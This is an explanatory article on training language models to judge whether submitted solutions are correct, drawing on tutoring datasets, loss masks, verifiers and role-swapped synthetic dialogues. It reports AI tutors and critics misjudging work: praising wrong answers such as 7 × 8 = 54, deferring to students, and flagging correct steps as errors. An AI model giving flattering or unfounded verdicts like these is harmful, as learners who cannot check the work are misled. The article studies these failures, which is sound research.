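# Training language models to judge whether a submitted solution is correct

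## The task of judging a submitted solution

Judging a submitted solution means deciding whether someone's worked answer to a problem is right and, if it is wrong, finding and explaining the mistake. Teachers do this when they mark homework, referees when they read a proof, and programmers when they review a colleague's change to a program. People now also give the task to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and can carry on a conversation. Students use these models heavily. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, report that the share of students in one introductory engineering course at Boston University who had never used a language model for the subject fell from 33% to 6% within a semester.

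### Inputs and outputs

The *submission* is the worked solution that a user gives the model to judge. A *critic* is a model that reads a problem and a submission and writes an assessment, the *critique*. Some critics also receive a *reference solution*, which is known to be correct. In other setups, only the people who build the training data have it.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that is typical of how developers pose the task. It instructs the model to read through the problem and then check every step of the solution for contradictions with the problem's conditions. The problem and the solution follow under separate headings. The model must end its reply with one of two fixed lines, one for a correct solution and one for an incorrect one, so a program can extract the decision without interpreting the prose.

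A critic's decision about whether a solution is correct is its *verdict*, the least it can produce. A fuller critique also identifies the *first-error step*, the earliest step that is wrong, and explains the error. It may add a correction or, for a learner, feedback that points towards the mistake without giving the answer. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for mathematics tutors, numbers a submission's steps from 1 to M and records the first-error step as e, with e = 0 if there is no mistake. The value of e also gives the verdict, since a submission is incorrect exactly when e is not 0. However, a critic can correctly judge that a solution is wrong without knowing where the error is.

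### One problem, five outputs

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, print a word problem about a space station made of three identical cylinders. Each cylinder contains 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the whole station has 72 rooms. How many kitchens does the station have? The reference solution divides 72 by 3 to get 24 rooms per cylinder, subtracts 12 and 7 to get 5 kitchens per cylinder, and multiplies by 3 to get 15. A student answers 5, in six steps:

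1. Each cylinder has 12 + 7 + x = 19 + x rooms, where x is the number of kitchens.
2. Three cylinders have 3(19 + x) = 57 + 3x rooms.
3. The station has 72 rooms, so 57 + 3x = 72.
4. Subtracting 57 gives 3x = 15.
5. Dividing by 3 gives x = 5.
6. Therefore the entire station has 5 kitchens.

The verdict is "incorrect", and the first error is in step 6. The explanation is that x is the number of kitchens in one cylinder, but the student reports it as the total for the station. A correction in the student's own style keeps the first five steps and changes the last to say that three cylinders with 5 kitchens each have 3x = 15 kitchens. The student had already written this number in step 4 without noticing what it represented. Feedback that withholds the answer could be a request to look again at step 1, say what x represents, and compare that with what the question asks for.

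According to the guidelines in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), such feedback should identify the mistake and address the misunderstanding behind it without giving the final answer, although giving the result of a substep is sometimes acceptable. It also must not invent errors in correct work. In the space-station problem, a reply can reveal little, because only one multiplication is missing and "multiply by three" would give away the answer. The system that Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) describe in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* verifies the student's solution before writing a reply, and teachers rated its replies as more targeted and more often correct.

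A critic can tell that this submission is wrong by comparing final answers, since 5 is not 15, but the number 5 does not show which step is faulty. Suppose a second student writes the same six lines but uses x for the number of kitchens on the whole station. Step 6 then reports x correctly. The first error is instead in step 1, because a single cylinder does not hold every kitchen on the station, so this student needs different help from the first.

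A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is correct either. Someone who subtracts the number of bathrooms from the number of bedrooms (12 − 7 = 5) and multiplies by three also gets 15, but those steps have nothing to do with the problem. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) quotes a real case, a solution which states that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. Both signs are wrong, but the errors cancel in the quotient, so the solution correctly concludes that the tangent of 315° is −1.

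A judge also cannot determine whether a solution is correct simply by comparing it with a reference solution. In the space station problem, the student's solution has six steps and uses an unknown, while the reference has three steps and no unknown. The number 5 appears in both. Srivatsa and colleagues found that the models they tested often failed to identify the faulty step even when given the reference solution.

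A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *miss* is an incorrect submission that the critic marks correct, and a *false alarm* is a correct submission that it marks incorrect. *EduWild* (2026), on the failures of teaching chatbots, gives an example of each: a bot congratulates a student who has written 7 × 8 = 54, and a bot rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer.

### How a model learns to judge

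A language model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. When someone asks for a judgement, the user's turn contains the problem, the submission and a question such as "Is my work correct?" The assistant's turn contains the critique.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers take a model that has already learned from general text and train it further on example conversations, adjusting its parameters so that the desired replies become more probable. The quantity they reduce, the loss, is

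L = −Σ mₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gives it after reading everything before it, and mₜ is either 1 or 0. The sequence of ones and zeros is the *loss mask*. A token with mₜ = 0 remains in view as context, but the model gets no training in writing it. For a critic this matters a good deal. With the user's turn masked, the space-station example trains the model to write a critique after reading six steps, the last of them false. Without the mask, the same example also trains it to write that the station has 5 kitchens.

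*Reinforcement learning* trains the critic on critiques it writes itself, so it needs no example critiques to copy. A rule or another model gives each critique a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded critiques more probable. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version for models that choose the better of two answers, where the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the known label and 0 if it does not. Applied to single submissions, that rule would give the full reward to a critique that calls the space-station solution incorrect and blames step 2.

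A *numerical verifier* reads the problem and the submission and returns only a number, usually the probability that the submission is correct. That is enough to rank a hundred candidate solutions, but a student told that the space-station answer had a 4% chance of being right would still not know what to fix. A critic writes out its reasons, which a person can check, and Sun and colleagues note that writing an analysis first often makes the verdict more accurate. Developers can also get a number from a model that writes, by asking it whether the answer has a flaw and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

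### From trained verifiers to written critiques

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) made the numerical approach prominent. Language models at the time often made a single mistake in a multi-step calculation and could not recover from it. The team collected 8,500 grade-school math problems, including the space station problem, in a dataset called GSM8K and fine-tuned a model to solve them. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time, the solver wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This helped about as much as using a solver 30 times the size.

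The labelling rule is easy to apply, but it would count the earlier solution that subtracts bathrooms from bedrooms as correct. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged such false positives. They also found that a small verifier worked well on a large solver's output, which suggested to them that it relied on coarse cues rather than checking solutions deeply. Results got worse with more than about 400 candidates per problem, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

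GSM8K is now almost too easy to be a useful test of how well models solve problems. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), three open models average 96.9% on it when each takes a majority vote over four attempts. Checking can still fail on problems this easy. In one transcript from the same paper, a model checks a solution to an altered problem in which Sara earns money for mowing a lawn only after the first four times. The model copies that condition word for word, then approves a solution that counts earnings from every mowing. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show how convincing a mistaken critique can look.

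Written critiques came instead from research on how people could supervise models on work too hard for them to evaluate unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, used summaries of a given aspect of a text as their main test case. They fine-tuned models to imitate contractors' critiques of summaries, computing the loss only on the human-written text. Evaluators who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than evaluators who worked alone.

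More critiques might only mean that people had accepted bad ones. To test this, the team asked some writers to hide a flaw in a summary. Evaluators with help found the flaw 45% of the time, and those without help found it 27% of the time. The writers considered about the same share of critiques valid in both groups (71% with help, 73% without), so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

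Saunders and colleagues also measured how much better a model is at telling good answers from bad than at saying what is wrong with the bad ones. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first method used the model's own yes-or-no score for whether an answer had flaws. The second used the model's written critiques. A human, or a program on the artificial tasks, checked whether each critique was valid and how serious a flaw it named, and the answer with the less serious flaw won. If choosing by score gives better answers than choosing by critique, the model can detect flaws that it does not put into words.

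On summaries, the score picked better than the critiques did, and the gap stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest. The same gap appeared in a logic task where the model has to find values that satisfy a formula. On addition and reading comprehension, the critiques picked better. The suspected reason was the method, since critiques got an outside check and scores did not. The result on summaries could also have another explanation, because a model might recognise a careless contractor's style and mark the answer down without having found any particular flaw. The measurement is therefore evidence, but not quite proof, that models sometimes detect more than they explain, and it gives no reason to expect that larger models alone would close the gap.

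Those models were from 2022. Apostolakis and colleagues tested thirteen models from 2026 on student solutions in statics, the study of forces in structures at rest. The models named the step with a planted error at least 90% of the time. The researchers did not grade the models' explanations, and they point out that a critic can name the right step for the wrong reason.

### Why solving is not judging

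A model that can solve a problem may still be unable to mark someone else's solution to it. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from psychology between reasoning about a problem, which is solving, and monitoring a piece of reasoning, which is judging. A solver chooses its own route, but a critic has to follow another's, keep track of what each symbol meant when it was introduced, and notice where the argument stops being valid. Solving the space-station problem gives the answer 15, which is enough to reach the verdict but not to locate the error in step 6.

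Solving and judging are overlapping skills. Sun and colleagues found that better solvers were better judges on average, and that judging accuracy rose to around 95% when the models received the correct answer. On individual problems, though, the models chose the wrong one of two answers for 14.9% to 35.2% of those they could solve. A model can also judge a solution correctly after failing to solve the problem itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a GPT-4 tutor that failed an algebra problem and then accepted a correct solution to it, although a critic that approved everything would have done the same.

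The strongest current models are good at both solving problems and judging solutions, but they rank differently on the two tasks. In tests by Apostolakis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol came second of thirteen at solving, with 95.5%, and seventh at confirming correct work that a student insisted was wrong, with 78%. GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 64.5% of the problems but confirmed the correct work in 76% of cases. The researchers did not also ask about the same work in neutral words, so deference to the student may explain part of this difference.

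Teaching is even further removed from solving, and a model can solve problems well but teach poorly. Macina and colleagues tested models mostly from 2024. One that specialised in mathematics solved 88% of its problems, but an automatic grader preferred its replies to a teacher's only 6% of the time. A model trained for tutoring solved 94% and was preferred 64% of the time, so one model can have both abilities.

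Errors in judging a solution matter most to people who cannot check the work themselves. An expert can overrule a bad critique, but a student who asks whether step 6 is right usually cannot tell, and is no better able to judge the reply. The student may give up a sound method after a false alarm, or repeat a missed error in the exam. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) contrasts flawed reasoning with invented references. Anyone can look up a reference, but detecting flawed reasoning takes knowledge of the subject, and beginners tend to miss it. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that learners overlook chatbot errors because they trust the system too much or have too much to take in at once. Yet at the end of the Boston statics course, 84% of the students agreed that they could tell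 whether an AI-generated solution was correct.

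## Training data from tutoring conversations

A tutoring conversation contains most of what a critic's training example needs: a problem, a student's attempt, and a reply from someone who has read the attempt. But tutors write their replies to help students learn, and a good tutor often does this without saying whether the work is right. Developers therefore have to convert the conversations before training critics on them, and how well that works depends on what the people who collected the conversations recorded alongside the chat.

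### From transcript to training example

*MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation about the following problem. Mina memorised 24 digits of pi, six times as many as Carlos, and Sam memorised six more than Carlos. How many did Sam memorise? The correct answer is 10, because Carlos memorised 24/6 = 4 digits. The student's solution has three steps: Carlos memorised 18 digits, Mina memorised 24, and Sam memorised 18 + 6 = 24. The teacher first asks where the 18 came from, and the student answers that it is 24 − 6. The teacher then asks what "six times as many" means for Carlos. The student works out 4 for Carlos and 10 for Sam, and the teacher praises both answers.

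To turn a transcript into a training example, a developer first has to find the student's attempt. This is easy in MathDial, which stores the student's written solution separately from the chat, but in raw chat logs the developer has to search for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, had logs from an online tutoring service for American primary schools, where tutors flagged mistakes with stock phrases. The researchers looked for three messages in a row: a tutor message with a question mark, a typed reply from the student, which they took as the attempt, and a tutor message with an expression such as "not quite", "good try" or "recheck".

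Such phrases can mislead when tutors write more freely. *TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of an English lesson held by text chat. The student writes, correctly, that the Nile is the longest river in the world, and the teacher answers "nearly there!" before setting the next item. The teacher apparently meant that the exercise was nearly over, but a search for encouraging phrases would label the student's sentence as a mistake.

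Next, the developer has to recover the problem the student was solving. Wang and colleagues kept the lesson topic and the last five messages before each mistake, but the problem was sometimes on a shared whiteboard and never appeared in the chat. If the developer cannot find it elsewhere, they have to discard the example, because it would train a critic to give verdicts without enough information.

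The usual target is the tutor's next turn. Yang and colleagues merge consecutive messages from the same person, then make one example from each suitable teacher turn, with the earlier dialogue as context. In MathDial's notation, slightly simplified, the model learns the probability

p(u | h, K, A) = ∏ₙ p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, h, K, A),

where u is the tutor's next turn, wₙ is its nth token and h is the conversation so far. K is background information (the problem, the reference solution and the student's solution), and A is the kind of move the teacher chose to make. The loss mask selects only the tutor's turn.

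For the conversation about pi, the target under this recipe is the teacher's question about where the 18 came from. It is a good question, but it doesn't answer a user who asks "Is my work correct?", so the last step is to add an explicit verdict. A converted reply could state that the solution is incorrect and that the first error is in step 1, because Mina's total is six times Carlos's and the student should have divided 24 by 6. The teacher's question could follow.

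MathDial has records to support that verdict, because the student's final answer differs from the reference answer and the teachers marked the line with the first error before they started to chat. Without such records, a person or a model has to infer the verdict from the tutor's reply. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained to do this for tests of LearnLM-Tutor, Google's tutoring model. The classifier reads a tutor's feedback and labels the student's answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or irrelevant. A developer could run a similar model over transcripts, though it would copy any wrong verdicts from the tutors.

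The critique can also rely on hindsight. The student explains the 18 only after the teacher asks, so whoever writes the critique has read an explanation that the critic will not see. The subtraction is easy to guess here, but in conversations where the student's thinking is less obvious, the converted example could train a critic to state guesses about it as fact.

### MathDial

Macina and colleagues wanted conversations in which tutors guide students instead of telling them the answer. Recordings of real lessons raise privacy concerns, and the teaching in earlier collections made by untrained crowdworkers was poor. The team therefore paired human teachers with a language model that played a student with a wrong solution.

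GPT-3.5 supplied the wrong solutions. For each problem from GSM8K, the team sampled 50 solutions and grouped the incorrect ones by final answer. If a* is the reference answer and aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, the wrong answer they chose was

â = argmax over a ≠ a* of Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

where the bracket counts 1 for each sample that ends in a. They then took one solution from that group. A mistake that recurs across samples is more likely to come from a confusion than from a slip. To remove slips that remained, the team dropped answers within 0.1 of the right one, which were mostly a matter of rounding, and checked the intermediate arithmetic with a calculator.

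The team queried GPT-3.5 on 5,684 problems this way, and it produced at least one usable wrong solution to 2,313 of them. Length limits reduced these to 1,379. The team also removed problems on which 49 or 50 of the samples gave the same wrong answer, which may mean that the reference answer was wrong. This left 1,131 problems. The mistakes in MathDial therefore come from a 2023 model, on problems that were hard for it. Teachers rated most of the mistakes as typical of a sixth-grader, but Macina and colleagues acknowledge that some real student confusions may be rare or missing in the dataset.

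An older model, InstructGPT, then played the student. Its prompt contained the problem, the wrong solution and one of six profiles, such as a student who has difficulty telling relevant information from irrelevant. It also told the model to believe its answer until the teacher had asked several good questions. The teachers were 91 people with teaching experience, and they could see the reference solution. Before writing each message they had to choose one of four moves:

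- *Focus* directs the student to the next useful step, for example by asking for a particular calculation.
- *Probing* asks the student to explain or test an idea, as in "Why do you think you need to add these numbers?"
- *Telling* gives away part of the strategy or the answer.
- *Generic* covers greetings and general questions, including a request to walk through the solution.

MathDial contains 2,861 conversations, which took about six minutes each, compared with 15 minutes in a pilot with two people. Focus was the most common teacher move, at 37% of teacher messages, and Telling was the rarest. Teachers reported resolving the confusion in almost 89% of conversations, though it must have helped that the simulated student was told to give way after good questions. *Intent Matters* (2025) builds on MathDial with finer labels for what each teacher message is meant to achieve.

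The team fine-tuned several small models on the conversations and compared them with ChatGPT, which received only a prompt. Three experts graded samples of the replies and judged 89% correct for a tuned model with 780 million parameters, 43% for ChatGPT and 98% for the human teachers. ChatGPT's figure is now outdated, since the 2026 models in the Boston statics tests found nearly all the planted errors. The 89% also doesn't measure how accurately the tuned model judges solutions, because a reply such as "What should you do next?" contains no mistake and can pass as correct whether or not the model detected an error in the solution.

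A second test had each tutor teach a simulated student. Within five turns, the student reached the right answer in 30% of conversations with the tuned model, 29% with ChatGPT, and 25% with a program that only asked "What is the next step?" Within ten turns, the student succeeded in 53% of conversations with ChatGPT and 39% with the tuned model, but ChatGPT gave away the answer in 32% of conversations, compared with 4% for the tuned model. In the original conversations with human teachers, the student succeeded 82% of the time. The tuned model's five-turn result is weak evidence that it had judged the student's work, because a program that judged nothing did almost as well.

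The tuned models had trouble with longer problems. Success within five turns was 65% on problems with two-step solutions but only 18% on those with three steps and 27% on those with four. The models also did worse on problems not in the training data, where their replies overlapped less with the teachers' wording. Adding the reference solution to the input raised the overlap score from 8.0 to 9.5, while adding the student's incorrect solution raised it only to 8.3. Some of this difference may arise because the conversation often repeats the student's work, but it still suggests that the models relied more on the reference solution than on the student's attempt. Macina and colleagues conclude that models need to reason better about students' solutions.

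Training on MathDial as collected teaches a model teaching style. Every student in the dataset starts with an incorrect solution, so a model can imitate the teachers' opening replies perfectly without deciding whether a submission is correct. The records attached to each conversation are more useful for training a critic than the conversation itself.

### The mixture behind LearnLM-Tutor

Jurenka and colleagues fine-tuned five successive versions of a tutor, M0 to M4, on a mixture of several kinds of data, which they changed as they went. The last version, M4, is LearnLM-Tutor.

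| Training data | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human tutoring | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Role-play between models | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dialogues made from GSM8K | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Conversations written with teachers | no | no | 10% | yes | double weight |
| Safety examples | no | no | no | 90% | yes |

In the role-play, one model was the student and another the tutor. When the student model entered a state called "make mistake", the software added this to the tutor model's prompt, so the tutor model was told that the work was flawed before it replied. Researchers then filtered and edited the dialogues by hand. The GSM8K dialogues started from human-written solutions that break each problem into guiding questions. Each tutor turn came from the next step of such a solution. A model wrote the student's replies, some of them wrong,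 and another model smoothed the wording. This method made the team more confident that the mathematics was right. For the last kind of conversation, teachers worked from a list of behaviours that each dialogue had to include, and edited snippets that an AI model suggested.

The team found that the data with more human writing mainly showed style, such as when to pause and how to encourage a student. The more synthetic data filled gaps in substance, including how to identify and correct mistakes. This second kind of data matters more for a critic, and it came largely from dialogues in which the software or a reference solution already determined what was wrong.

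The tutoring data came from 100 recorded 45-minute sessions between paid learners and teachers, each based on an educational video. Participants found strict turn-taking unnatural, so the team let them send messages at any time. A student's question could then arrive in the middle of an explanation, and the transcript no longer showed which message answered which. Participants also discussed their payment and the study's interface, and tutors talked about their own feelings and experiences. Some tutors taught poorly by chat. The team judged the data too noisy and dropped it after M1.

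They also had a more basic objection, that copying even an excellent human tutor could produce a poor AI tutor. A human tutor can see a student's expression and rely on social norms to keep the student working through a series of questions, whereas people readily demand a direct answer from an AI system or leave. The objection applies less to a critic, whose job is to give the direct answer, but it is another reason to rewrite the tutor's turn instead of copying it.

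Teachers' ratings rose after the recordings were removed from the training data, from 0.59 for M1 to 0.89 for M2 on teaching quality and from 0.73 to 0.79 on accuracy. M2's training data also added the GSM8K dialogues and the first teacher-written conversations, so the rise can't be attributed to dropping the recordings. Recorded tutoring can still help. *ConvoLearn* (Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam, 2026) cites TeachLM, a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real one-to-one tutoring. It asked more varied questions than the untuned models and kept conversations going for about 50% more turns. These improvements are in style and don't show whether the model got better at judging solutions.

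Tests of LearnLM-Tutor's feedback gave mixed results. On homework problems, it was worse than its base model, a prompted Gemini 1.0, at recognising correct solutions, but mostly better at noticing and explaining mistakes. On quiz questions, it recognised 82% of correct answers against Gemini's 71%, and 71% of incorrect answers against 69%. Training on tutoring conversations may make a model more likely to find fault with complete solutions, but the quiz results are evidence against a general bias of that kind.

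### Labels for errors and strategies

Transcripts don't record what a tutor noticed, so Wang and colleagues tried to capture this in a dataset called Bridge. They interviewed experienced maths teachers about how they respond to mistakes and identified three decisions that teachers make before replying: what kind of error the student made, what strategy to use, and what the strategy is for. Teachers then labelled 700 excerpts from the tutoring service's chats with these decisions and wrote better replies than the original tutors had.

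In one excerpt, a student answers that 15 − 6 is 11, and the tutor replies only "That was a good effort." Without any labels in its prompt, GPT-4 congratulated the student on a correct answer. With the expert's labels, it worked through the subtraction and reached 9. Teachers compared GPT-4's replies with those of the original tutors on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the new reply. The average preference was 0.54 without labels, 0.32 with random labels, 0.95 with the experts' labels and 1.02 when GPT-4 chose its own. The experts' replies scored 1.26.

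Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to good decisions about how to teach, and the poor result with random labels supports this explanation. But almost every error type, from "guess" to "careless", also implies that the student is wrong. In the subtraction example, GPT-4 questioned or corrected the answer whenever it had a label, even a random one. This is only one example from a 2023 model, but it suggests that part of the benefit may come from telling the model that there is a mistake.

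Bridge comes closer to training judgement than MathDial's dialogues do, because an expert has to diagnose the error before replying. But the diagnosis describes how well the student understands, not which step is wrong. The dataset is also small, with 420 training examples. The team fine-tuned two small models on it, but the replies were so poor that they left them out of the paper. The gains for GPT-4 come from labels in the prompt, not from training.

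TACT (2026) includes labels for both teacher and student turns. Yang and colleagues built its 2,702 training examples from 260 real English lessons, held by text chat between two teachers and 13 learners. The teacher labels give the purpose of each turn, with 13 options that include confirming an answer, flagging an error and giving a hint. The student labels describe the student's turn and, if the student was attempting an exercise, record whether the attempt was adequate or needed repair, which amounts to a judgment of correctness.

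Two annotators independently labelled 20 contexts and agreed completely on whether the answer needed repair. They agreed less on the teacher's strategy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, but it suggests that people find it easier to agree on whether an answer needs repair than on how a teacher is responding to it. The developers added the repair label to the prompt as a hint for half of the examples, but the training target was always the teacher's actual reply, never the label.

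Imitation alone raised the 4-billion-parameter base model's score on a test of 78 contexts only from 0.63 to 0.66, well within the margin of error. The model had seen only about 150 examples, at a very low learning rate, so the result is poor evidence about what fuller training would do. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.83, using a judge model that could see the teacher's real reply and the hidden labels. This scoring rewards correct verdicts to some extent. On the same test, the base model got the lowest marks for answering "Not quite!" to a student who had understood an exercise correctly, and again for praising a sentence in which the teacher had flagged an error. But the score also depends on tone, brevity and how much of the work the tutor leaves to the student, so a higher total doesn't show how much the verdicts improved.

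ConvoLearn trains only teaching style. Sharma and colleagues had 323 certified teachers write the tutor's side of 2,134 conversations about Earth science, with a model playing the student. Each conversation opens with a question, such as what the best evidence is that the continents have moved, rather than a submission to judge. The labels describe qualities of the teaching, such as whether the tutor asks for evidence or prompts the student to reflect. Teachers gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,250 of the better conversations an average rating of 3.49 out of 5, close to the 3.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sharma and colleagues caution that imitation teaches the surface form of good teaching, and that a model may not learn when or why a particular move is appropriate.

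### Weaknesses as data for critics

Teachers who correct indirectly are usually following instructions. MathDial's guidelines instructed teachers not to simply tell students what was right or wrong. One of Jurenka and colleagues' automatic tests is stricter and counts even confirming that a student is correct as giving away the answer, so a tutor with a perfect score would be useless to someone who wants a verdict. It is also hard to infer from an indirect reply whether the teacher thought a step was correct. A teacher can ask "Why do you think you need to add these numbers?" about a wrong step, or about a correct one that the student should be able to justify.

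Transcripts that show an answer is wrong seldom show where the error is. Bridge's "careless" label could apply to any line of a long calculation, and TACT's "needs repair" covers the whole attempt. A developer who wants to know the first incorrect step has to pay someone to mark it, as Macina and colleagues did, or infer it from the tutor's questions. Even in MathDial, the teacher's opening message is usually general, often a request to repeat the question or the solution, so the turn right after the submission may be unrelated to the error.

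Correct submissions are scarce because tutoring tends to start when something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues searched for mistakes on purpose. Fateen and Mine (2024), in *Developing a Tutoring Dialog Dataset to Optimize LLMs for Educational Use*, made a simulated student begin every reading-comprehension session with a wrong choice and told the tutor model so in its prompt. The effect on a critic follows from the loss. Suppose that a fraction q of the training submissions are incorrect and that the critic cannot yet tell them apart. If it gives "incorrect" the probability p, its average loss on the verdict is

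−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. If every submission is incorrect, q = 1, and the critic can reduce this loss to zero by rejecting everything. It would have no misses at all, but every correct submission would be a false alarm.

The later turns of a dialogue help only a little. In the conversation about pi, the student's 24/6 = 4 and 4 + 6 = 10 are both correct, and the teacher confirms them, but they are single steps taken with help. A critic also needs complete solutions that are correct at every step. The 50 samples behind each MathDial problem are one possible source, since many of them reached the reference answer, but someone would still have to check their reasoning.

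Finally, tutors make mistakes, and a model trained on their replies learns to repeat them. The labels in Bridge include "imprecise", which covers both students who are not exact enough and tutors who are too picky. In one excerpt, a tutor marks "the dimensional area" wrong because the expected answer was "area". In another, a child describes area as "spase in side sompthing", and the expert replies "Yes well done!", even though the search had flagged the exchange as a mistake. A critic trained on the tutors' reactions would learn to mark correct answers wrong because of their wording or spelling.

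Accepting a wrong answer is at least as harmful as rejecting a correct one, and models that write the tutor's side of a conversation make this error too. In a pilot for MathDial, InstructGPT received a prompt that included the correct solution and wrote both sides of a conversation about how many pills someone takes in two weeks at two pills every six hours. The student states that 24/6 = 3, and the tutor replies "That's correct!" At the end, the tutor praises the student's answer of 84 pills, although the correct answer is 112.

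## Synthetic dialogues and swapped roles

Human tutoring conversations are expensive to collect and contain few correct submissions, so developers also use language models to write conversations. They often swap roles along the way, and "role swap" can mean any of three operations:

- *Role-play*: one instance of a model writes the student's messages and another writes the teacher's.
- *Relabelling*: a developer takes a finished dialogue and trains a model to write the student's messages instead of the teacher's.
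- *Resubmission*: a developer takes a solution that a model wrote as its own answer and moves it into the user's turn, so that a model has to judge it.

### One dialogue, three swaps

Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/4 by adding the numerators and the denominators separately, and answers 2/6. The teacher says this is incorrect and asks whether 2/6 is more or less than 1/2. The student sees that it is less, rewrites 1/2 as 2/4, and gets 3/4. The teacher confirms the new answer.

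A developer produces this dialogue by prompting one model instance to play a student who is bad at fractions and another to play the teacher. Chat models write in the assistant's turn, so each instance receives its own messages as the assistant's and its partner's as the user's. Writing the dialogue doesn't update either instance's weights. Afterwards, the developer labels the teacher as the assistant and the student as the user, then fine-tunes a tutor model on the dialogue with a loss mask that keeps only the teacher's tokens.

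Relabelling inverts the mask, so if mₜ is the tutor's mask at token t, the student model's mask is 1 − mₜ. The model learns to write 2/6 and, after the tutor's question, 3/4. It doesn't learn to write the correction, so it becomes a simulated student rather than a critic. A developer can also train one model on both roles. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) makes two training examples from each dialogue, one for each role, each with its own system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) and the other party's turns masked. The trained model can then play both sides of a conversation if the software switches the system prompt at every turn.

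In resubmission, a model first tries to solve the problem and answers 2/6 in its own turn. The developer compares this with the known answer, moves the solution into the user's turn, adds "Is this correct?" and trains a critic on a new reply. The reply could be that the solution is incorrect because the denominators can't be added. The rest of the dialogue isn't needed.

| Part of the dialogue | Role-play, training a tutor | Relabelling, training a student | Resubmission, training a critic |
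|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of 2/6 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 0 |
| Reply to that answer | m = 1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
| Revised answer of 3/4 | m = 0 | m = 1 | not used |
| Confirmation | m = 1 | m = 0 | not used |

Role-play and resubmission have the same mask in the first two rows, but in role-play the model was prompted to make the mistake, whereas in resubmission it made the mistake while attempting a correct solution.

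### TutorChat

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, had two instances of ChatGPT generate roughly 1.5 million general conversations. When the instance playing the user received only the conversation so far, it tended to start acting as the assistant, a problem they call "role exchange". They added prompts describing different user personalities and filtered out overly polite phrases such as "Thank you".

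In *Language Models as Science Tutors*, Chevalier, Geng and colleagues (2024) applied the method to teaching. To build their dataset, TutorChat, they split 1,685 open textbooks into 78,000 chapters and had OpenAI's models write 78,000 dialogues about them, with an average of 15 turns and 1,800 words. Pairs of GPT-3.5 instances wrote about 60% of the dialogues, and a single GPT-4 instance wrote both sides of each of the others. The GPT-4 dialogues were more factual and more challenging, but the GPT-3.5 dialogues sounded more like real conversations.

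In "open-book" dialogues, the teacher and student both have the chapter, and the student asks about it. In "closed-book" dialogues, only the teacher sees the chapter and teaches from it, so a reader can follow the conversation without the textbook. Each kind makes up a little over 40% of the data. The remaining 15% are exams with solutions. GPT-4 wrote these without a conversation because this led it to include harder reasoning.

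The team used 16 prompt templates that describe different personalities. Strong students are confident and knowledgeable, and weak students are unfocused and prone to error. One weak-student prompt describes someone who drifts off, misses key points and asks about things the teacher has already covered. The teacher paired with this student is strict and insists on precise answers.

For training, the teacher becomes the assistant and the student becomes the user. Open-book dialogues keep the chapter in front as context, with no loss on its text, and closed-book dialogues omit it. The loss usually covers only the teacher's tokens, but for the exams and the GPT-4 dialogues with a strong student, the model trains on the whole text to get better at answering questions. The software also randomly labels exam questions as the user's and answers as the assistant's, or the reverse, or keeps plain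 question and answer labels. Chevalier and colleagues say that these choices together raised test scores by several points in preliminary experiments, but they give no separate result for the relabelling.

Synthetic teachers also misjudge students' work. In a sample dialogue written by GPT-4, the student has to find the determinant of a matrix with 3 − λ and 2 − λ on the diagonal and 1 and 0 off it. The student correctly writes (3 − λ)(2 − λ) − (0)(1) = λ² − 5λ + 6. The teacher replies "Almost there, but be careful" and restates the rule the student has just applied. The student repeats the result, and this time the teacher accepts it. A model trained on this dialogue learns to flag correct work as wrong. Later in the dialogue, the teacher gives a wrong condition for one of the eigenvectors, but the student finds the right vector anyway.

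### TutorEval and the weak students

To test the tutors, Chevalier and colleagues built TutorEval. Seventeen researchers with teaching experience wrote 834 questions about 202 textbook chapters and listed the key points a good teacher would cover in answering each one. GPT-4 is given the chapter, question and key points, and grades the tutor's answer from 0 to 3 for presentation and, separately, for correctness. The team mainly reports correctness, rescaled to 100.

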